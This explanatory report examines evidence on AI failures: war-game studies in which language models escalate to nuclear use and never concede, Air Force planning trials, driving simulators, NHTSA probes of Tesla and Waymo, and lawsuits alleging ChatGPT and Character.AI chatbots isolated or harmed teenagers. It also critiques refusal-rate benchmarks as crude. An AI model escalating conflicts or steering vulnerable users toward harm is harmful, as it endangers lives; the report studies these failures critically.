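GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. GPT-4 and GPT-4o let the AI weapon select targets more often than the experts did, but they also more often told the crew to hold fire unless fired upon, so they did not simply prefer violence. Among teams that tried to calm the crisis in the first move, 65% of the experts' teams and 86% of GPT-4o's took aggressive action in the second.

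The president's orders were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding these orders to the prompt made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed with one another, and describing all of them as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices. An officer who used these models to rehearse how different people might react would therefore have learned very little.

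Games like these take too long to repeat for every new model. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses a multiple-choice test instead. The researchers came from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that also develops military decision software. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, such as a border dispute in which a country can accept an old treaty or send in troops. The team turned these into 66,473 questions by changing the names of the countries.

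Of seven models tested in December 2024, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were much more cautious. When the only choice was whether to use force, three models recommended it to the US and the UK more than half the time, but none did so for China, Russia or India. The pattern was similar when only scenarios common to all five countries were used.

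The results also depend on which options a model is given. Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the three models that often chose force, but it usually threatened force instead when that was an option. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that most of these questions have no correct answer. A country under attack may be right to fight back, so the share of forceful answers is not an error rate. A foreign ministry could still use the test to find out whether a model's tendencies conflict with the ministry's policy.

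### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

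At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 16 games (76%). The first three columns of figures below are shares of each model's 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two appearances. The last two columns exclude games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
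|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it seem much more restrained than it was. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

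No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

With only 21 games, sampling error alone means the true rate of tactical nuclear use could be anywhere from about 76% to nearly 100%. The game's rules are a bigger problem than the small sample. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a big enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the rules counted the result as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. The models could see after each turn that escalation had gained territory, so a model playing to win had good reason to escalate. The rules don't fully explain the models' choices, however, since GPT-5.2 mostly held back in the open-ended games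 and lost all four it played against other models.

The game also included accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme, and only the side responsible knew that it was a mistake. Two of the three all-out wars started this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Claude may have avoided starting an all-out war only by luck. That is a good reason not to rank the models by the fourth column. But in those two games GPT-5.2 had still deliberately chosen extreme actions, a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

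No people played Payne's game, so it cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than human leaders would be under the same rules. Payne compares the models with the record since 1945, in which no crisis between great powers has led to nuclear use, but accepts that this record may be partly due to luck. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of test to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control.

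### Does a game without stakes say anything about real tools?

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes how Payne's results led to headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. Armed forces, however, use tools such as Maven to advise commanders rather than replace them. The models in these games had no superior officer or lawyer and faced no consequences for their decisions. Payne agrees that nobody is proposing to let a language model make nuclear decisions.

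Human war games also have no real stakes, yet armed forces have learned from them for decades. In the study by Lamparth and colleagues, the experts and the models played the same game, which partly answers the objection that such games are artificial. Rivera and colleagues add that real operators would also give a model goals and background, much as the prompts in their own study did.

The simplified rules may explain much of the escalation. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on early American war games, in which replacing human players with computer models also led to more nuclear use, long before language models existed. Jensen and colleagues mention another war game in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation. The percentages therefore poorly predict what a fielded tool would recommend. The finding that a deadline or an order can change a model's choices is more useful, because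 evaluators can test a fielded tool for the same weakness.

Armed forces are also bringing AI into their own war games. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a senior US Air Force official's prediction that AI will transform these games. If officers practise against a model that never makes concessions, they may come to expect the same of a real enemy. The model's behaviour could then affect war plans even if it never advises a commander.

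### The Air Force's planning contests

The US Air Force's three DASH experiments of 2025 were closer to real staff work. Software and military staff planned operations such as striking a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. The Air Force said that AI made planning seven times faster in the first experiment, without more mistakes.

In the second experiment, AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that some of the AI plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so a tired officer could easily miss them. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools.

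The software did much better in the third experiment, in September 2025. The problems included moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled navy ship. According to the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of people's plans. People took about 19 minutes, and the software took less than one.

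The Air Force judged the plans itself. Its account omits who the judges were, whether they knew which plans came from software, how many plans they assessed and how the other tools scored. If several tools are about equally good, the best score will partly reflect luck.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot parts of them. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data by hand so that its software could use them, which real staff would seldom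 have time to do in a crisis. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that producing such plans is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a unit can carry out.

The organisers also could not fully simulate the weather, so they announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed. The third experiment is therefore weak evidence that developers have fixed the weather-related mistakes of the second. Ohlund's team said it saw no hallucinations, which suggests that some of the tools used language models, but the Air Force has not said which.

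AI systems can produce solutions faster than any staff can check them closely. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that AI systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Even if 97% were workable, about 180 would not be. Staff would have to rely on the software to choose a few, so the error rate among those few matters more than the average across all the solutions.

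The Air Force says people will make the final decisions, so the most useful comparison would be between staff who have the tool and similar staff who don't. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that a research unit collected data on operators' performance and workload during the second experiment. Such data could help show whether officers correct the software's mistakes or approve them.

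### Replayed and reactive traffic

Simulation is routine in the car industry. Waymo says its software has driven billions of miles in simulation, many times the distance it has driven on real roads.

The simplest way to test a driving model is to replay a recorded drive and compare the path the model plans with the path the human driver took. Engineers call this open-loop testing, because the model's decisions do not affect what happens next. A model that drifts 10 centimetres to the left every second would leave its lane on a real road within about ten seconds. In a replay, the next image still comes from the middle of the lane, so the errors never add up. The comparison can also penalise a safe path because the human driver chose a different one.

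In a closed-loop simulation, each decision moves the car, and the next image shows the road from its new position. The other road users have to react as well. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, a driver behind who follows the recording will hit it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. But if simulated drivers always give way, an aggressive driving model will look safer than it is.

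The simulator must also produce images that no camera ever took. Methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings break down when the car strays too far from the original route. The Waymo World Model generates the scene instead. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large collection of videos and creates interactive 3D worlds. With further training, it learned to produce lidar data that matches the camera images.

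In Waymo's simulator, engineers can change what the car does, rearrange the road and traffic, or add snow or darkness by describing it in words. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo's sensors would have detected. Waymo uses the simulator to test, for example, whether a car that gave way could safely have gone first. The accuracy of the answer depends on whether the simulated drivers react as real ones would have.

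Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. Simulating such scenes is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, because the cars may never encounter them in testing. But engineers have fewer real recordings of rarer scenes to compare with the simulations. Waymo's description includes many videos but no measurement of realism and no failure rates.

### Do driving models look at the road?

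A vision-language model can answer a question about a road scene correctly without using the image. For example, it may say that a car should slow down at a junction because that is usually right. To test for this, Xie, Kong and colleagues put roughly 20,000 driving questions to 12 models in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), using clear images, damaged images and no image. The models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or on clues in the question, especially when the image was damaged or missing.

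A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice something unexpected, such as a police officer stopping traffic at a green light. The study did not test the systems that Waymo or Tesla use on the road. Those systems also have to plan the car's path, and how well a model answers questions might not match how well it steers.

Language models also answer drivers' questions. *DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026) measured how often six models refused unsafe requests. For technical risks, refusal rates ranged from 19% for DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral-Small to 58% for Gemma 2 9B. For social risks such as stereotyping, they ranged from 0% for GPT-4o mini to 86% for Claude 3 Haiku. The social-risk rates are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven prompts.

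Refusal is also a crude measure of safety. The paper's examples of potentially harmful questions include whether a driver can overtake on the right if the left lane is blocked. A good assistant might explain the local rule and the danger instead of refusing. The models tested are small or old, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about the assistants in new cars.

### What a realism score measures

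Waabi, which develops self-driving vehicles, has published a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*. The score comes from the company's own paired tests, which measure how closely the vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving in the real world. Waymo says its simulator has "the highest level of realism to date", but like other companies it has not published a comparable score.

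Paired testing is a good method because it compares the simulator with real driving. But a score of 99.7% does not mean that the simulator predicts 99.7% of crashes. If, for example, the score meant that the simulated and real drives matched 99.7% of the time, and dangerous moments made up 0.1% of driving, the simulator could be wrong in every dangerous moment and still get that score. Paired tests also cover only situations that a company can safely create in the real world, which excludes most serious crashes.

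Mary Cummings, who has advised NHTSA on safety, told Axios that companies are not testing their simulators enough, and called it "the ultimate in hubris" to both build and validate the simulators with simulated data. Koopman asked where the ground truth is when one AI system tests another. Both criticisms apply most strongly to companies that rely on simulation alone. Waymo also has a record of driving on real roads, which is evidence about its cars but doesn't show how well its simulator predicts crashes.

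### From simulated failures to real ones

To estimate a real crash rate from simulated failures, engineers multiply how often each situation occurs on the road by the chance of a crash in that situation, then add up the results. Suppose another driver cuts in suddenly once every 10,000 miles, and the car crashes in one of every 50,000 simulated cut-ins. Cut-ins then add one crash per 500 million miles to the estimate. If real drivers cut in more sharply than simulated ones, and the true chance of a crash is one in 5,000, the correct figure is one crash per 50 million miles. The estimate also leaves out crashes in situations that nobody thought to simulate.

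A company could test the whole calculation by publishing a predicted crash rate before it releases new software, then comparing it with the actual rate. Waymo drives enough to do this for ordinary crashes within a few months. An accurate prediction would make the simulator's estimates for deadly crashes more credible but would not prove them, because a simulator that is accurate for minor collisions in slow traffic can still be wrong about high-speed ones. Axios reports that regulators may eventually use simulated driving tests to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough. Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, argues that companies should first have to prove that their simulators are realistic.

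Armed forces could check their planning tools in a similar way. They could run a tool alongside staff in exercises where the organisers know the right answers, then compare its error rate there with its error rate in real operations, once investigators have established what was at each target. There is no real error rate for nuclear crises, so researchers can use war games to compare how much models escalate under the same rules, but not to estimate how likely any of them is to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

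## Incidents, official investigations and lawsuits

Investigators work back from a failure to its cause. From logs, video, internal documents and witnesses, they can learn what a system detected, what it did next and whether a person could have stepped in, none of which can be learned from a crash total or a test score. But because they only pick cases where something went wrong, they rarely learn how often the system worked properly. Nine crashes in fog and glare would be alarming if the cars had driven a million miles in such conditions, but much less so over a billion miles.

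NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, investigates suspected defects in stages, and opening an investigation does not mean it has found a defect. It first conducts a preliminary evaluation to decide whether there is enough evidence to continue. If there is, it studies the cause in depth in an engineering analysis, after which it can press the manufacturer for a recall.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

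In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD, Tesla's supervised driving system, after four crashes in poor visibility. By 18 March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The investigation now covers 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

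Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. It also added software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. The suspected defect is in this software. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each of those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

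Tesla started work on an update to the software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025 Tesla announced another improvement, which it said removes the problem of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released it or to which cars.

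The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA learned of two of the crashes from Tesla and the rest from mandatory crash reports or the press, and none from a driver's complaint.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests for information, with a reply due on 12 August (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency suspects that the drivers may not have known that the system could no longer handle the conditions, or that they had to intervene. It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asks whether some of Tesla's public statements are accurate, including the claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout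 conditions".

One request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that someone at Tesla thought radar helped in poor visibility, but the contents are not public. The nine crashes support part of the case for extra sensors because they show one way a camera-only car can fail, though not that such a car crashes more often overall. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage with FSD on and off, but that would not give a crash rate for fog and glare unless Tesla also knows how many of those miles its cars drove in those conditions.

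### Red lights, wrong lanes and school zones

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into FSD breaking traffic laws. It had 58 reports at the time, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles, essentially every Tesla with the system.

Most reports involve a car that entered a junction on a red light or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic. Six of the red-light cases ended in a collision with other vehicles, and four of those caused injuries. In some cases, FSD stopped correctly at the light and then set off while it was still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and the agency took this as a sign that the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action at that junction. The investigation will have to determine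 whether it also removed the cause elsewhere.

This time 44 of the 58 reports were complaints to the agency. None of the poor-visibility cases began with a complaint, possibly because drivers notice when their car runs a red light but may not realise that glare has blinded its cameras. By December the number of complaints had reached 62, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). News of an investigation prompts people to come forward, so the increase doesn't show that the software got worse. One report per 50,000 cars isn't an error rate either, because a driver who brakes in time will usually drive on without reporting it.

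NHTSA is asking whether even an attentive driver would have had time to react. PBS's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes* reports that many drivers told regulators the car gave them no warning. If the car changes lanes into oncoming traffic with a second's notice, the driver is legally in charge but may be unable to prevent the crash. The agency has asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the traffic violation, which could settle whether the driver in that crash had time to react.

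In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a deadly 2019 crash involving Autopilot and awarded more than $240 million in damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Autopilot in 2019 was much simpler than today's FSD, so the verdict is weak evidence about the current software, but it showed that a jury may hold the maker liable even when the driver was supposed to be supervising.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a driving system was on. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in New Jersey in August 2026, in which a Tesla crossed the grass median and killed the driver of an oncoming car. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Tesla's report to NHTSA listed its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged", but the company had redacted much of the report. From the published record, the system may have caused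 the driver to lose control, or the driver may have overridden it.

Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate. In September 2026 a petitioner alleged that Tesla's driverless robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. On 9 October the agency opened a file to decide whether to grant the petition. The file lists four reports and no crashes. Unlike the other two cases, this one concerns cars with no supervising driver. It is separate from NHTSA's query about how Tesla certified the Cybercab. The videos can show that a car was speeding on those occasions, but not how often this happens, because the petitioner chose which videos to send.

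### Waymo's recalls

Waymo owns its cars and stores their data, so its recall reports explain causes in more detail. The most instructive report concerns school buses. In the US, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that press reports prompted the first investigation, in October 2025.

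Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because their software treated them as blocking the bus. Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. This change affected an existing feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated 3,067 vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 police citations and no collisions.

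The fault arose from how a changed prediction interacted with a reasonable courtesy, though neither feature was dangerous by itself. Testing the new predictions alone could easily have missed it, which is a reason to retest the whole system after every release.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

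In this case the software behaved cautiously, and the human supervising it made the mistake. The model is therefore not to blame for every violation, and adding a human does not always make a system safer. The case also shows how a fix can work as designed while the dangerous behaviour continues for another reason.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the recall was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Austin's school district has documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a pupil was crossing. Atlanta's schools have recorded six. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo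 pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

The freeway recall followed a similar course. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

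Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes an update that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

Another recall, of 3,791 vehicles, followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo detected deep floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in anyway. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from roads that might flood while it worked on a final fix. A company that controls its whole fleet can quickly reduce risk this way without understanding the model's error, but makers of privately owned cars would find it harder to do the same.

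In all three recalls, the cars often detected the bus, the cones or the water but then prioritized something else. Engineers would have had to specify in advance how a car should rank its goals in situations they had not thought of, since more accurate sensors would not have fixed the problem.

In Waymo's most publicised collision, on 23 January 2026, a driverless car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and estimated, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The car may have driven well, but a careful human driver might have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is examining the case.

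### Lawsuits over chatbots

Most case evidence about chatbots comes from lawsuits, in which each side presents the parts of the record that help it. Neither the allegations in a complaint nor the company's reply is a court finding.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. In October they added a claim that, before Adam died, OpenAI had weakened its rules for conversations about suicide.

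In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use, which forbid users to bypass its safeguards. By early 2026, no court had decided which account was right.

The two sides' figures are compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still do harm in its other replies. If that happened here, the system detected the danger but responded badly, and a test that checks only whether a reply mentions a crisis line would have given it a good score. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, but this was a general statement and not an admission about this case.

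In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for suicides in four of them and for delusions or breakdowns in the other three. In December the estate of a woman in Connecticut sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the paranoid beliefs of her son, who killed her and then himself.

The best-known case against Character.AI ended without a trial. Megan Garcia sued the company in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that its characters had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and had not responded properly when he talked about killing himself. Character.AI denied responsibility and argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output as speech.

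In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defectively designed product. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss must assume the allegations are true, so Conway made no finding about why the boy died. Her decision gave other families a way to bring similar claims.

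Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and others from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. A settlement can spare a family years in court, but it also ends the process that might have made internal test results and safety discussions public. Pressure on Character.AI had already led it to stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.

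The number of lawsuits is almost useless for judging how dangerous chatbots are. Nearly 50,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If one in ten of them had used ChatGPT in their last weeks, about 5,000 deaths a year would follow ChatGPT use even if it had no effect on anyone. But families can sue only if they find the conversations, and most young people who ask chatbots about their mental health tell nobody. Chatbots could therefore have contributed to many more or many fewer deaths than there are lawsuits.

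### Few recorded losses in finance

Few losses from a chatbot's financial advice are on public record. The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. Its entry *AI Chatbots Give Inconsistent and Biased Financial Advice, Study Finds* classes a study as an "AI incident". The study compared the advice seven chatbots gave to invented households. The entry names no one who lost money, and an AI system wrote the explanation of why the study counts as harm. Counting failures with such a database therefore requires reading the entries first.

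In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that they had made false claims about their use of AI. The charges were not about bad advice from a model. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in 2023 that bank customers had complained of trouble getting correct answers from chatbots or reaching a person, but many of those chatbots were simple scripted ones.

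In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. The passenger won because he had a screenshot and a definite loss, and because the airline's own policy contradicted the chatbot's answer.

Someone who follows ChatGPT's advice on a pension usually has none of these. A loss that appears only years later is hard to distinguish from the effect of a bad market. The person may have deleted the conversation, or may never learn that the advice was poor. In Britain they also can't complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, so the case is missing from its complaint figures. The short list of known losses is therefore weak evidence that the advice is safe.

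### A strike on a school in Iran

The 2026 strike that raised the most questions about AI hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February, the first day of the war. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. Officials who described the inquiry said staff had based the target's coordinates on out-of-date intelligence. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base, and its building had once been part of the base.

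Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon whether the Maven system had helped to select the school. The reported error could have happened with or without AI. A person looking up an old database entry can make the same mistake, but software could have passed it on faster if it proposed the target from that entry or ranked the target high enough that staff checked it quickly. The claim that Claude or another language model chose the school is conjecture.

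To settle it, investigators would need Maven's records of who or what proposed the target, what information was on the screen and how long each reviewer spent on it, and they would need to publish at least a summary. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery, a simpler system, shot down a British Tornado jet over the border between Iraq and Kuwait and killed both crew. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main findings a year later. It found that the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, that its criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the Patriot's crew had little time to decide.

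### What companies and armed forces have to report

The four fields differ in how much the public knows about failures largely because the law requires different reports.

| Field | What someone has to report | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Driving (US) | Crashes with automation on in the last 30 seconds (for Level 2, only serious ones), and safety defects | Individual crashes, often redacted, and the causes of recalls |
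| Mental health | Deaths and serious injuries linked to approved medical devices; in California, crisis referrals by companion chatbots from July 2027 | Mainly what families allege in court |
| Finance | Customers' complaints against authorised firms | Totals for firms, but nothing about general chatbots |
| Military (US) | Civilian casualties, in an annual report to Congress | Some casualty figures, with no duty to state what software contributed |

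Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision the same day and filed the required report five days later. No similar rule makes an American chatbot company report a user's suicide. The duty to report deaths linked to medical devices doesn't cover general chatbots, because they are not sold as medical devices. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it is aimed at catastrophes such as a loss of control over a model, and one user's death would not normally qualify.

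Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission, including deaths to which an AI system indirectly led. Officials need not publish these reports, and a company files one only after it accepts that there may be a link between its model and the incident. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they measure their chatbots' effects on children, but the order was for a one-off study and created no continuing duty to report.

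In driving, too, what becomes public depends on what the law counts as an incident. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone is not a crash, so Waymo did not have to include it in its crash reports. The cases became known because journalists reported them and Austin's school buses have cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. Outsiders cannot observe conversations with a chatbot in this way. The Raines learned what their son had discussed with ChatGPT by looking through his phone after he died.
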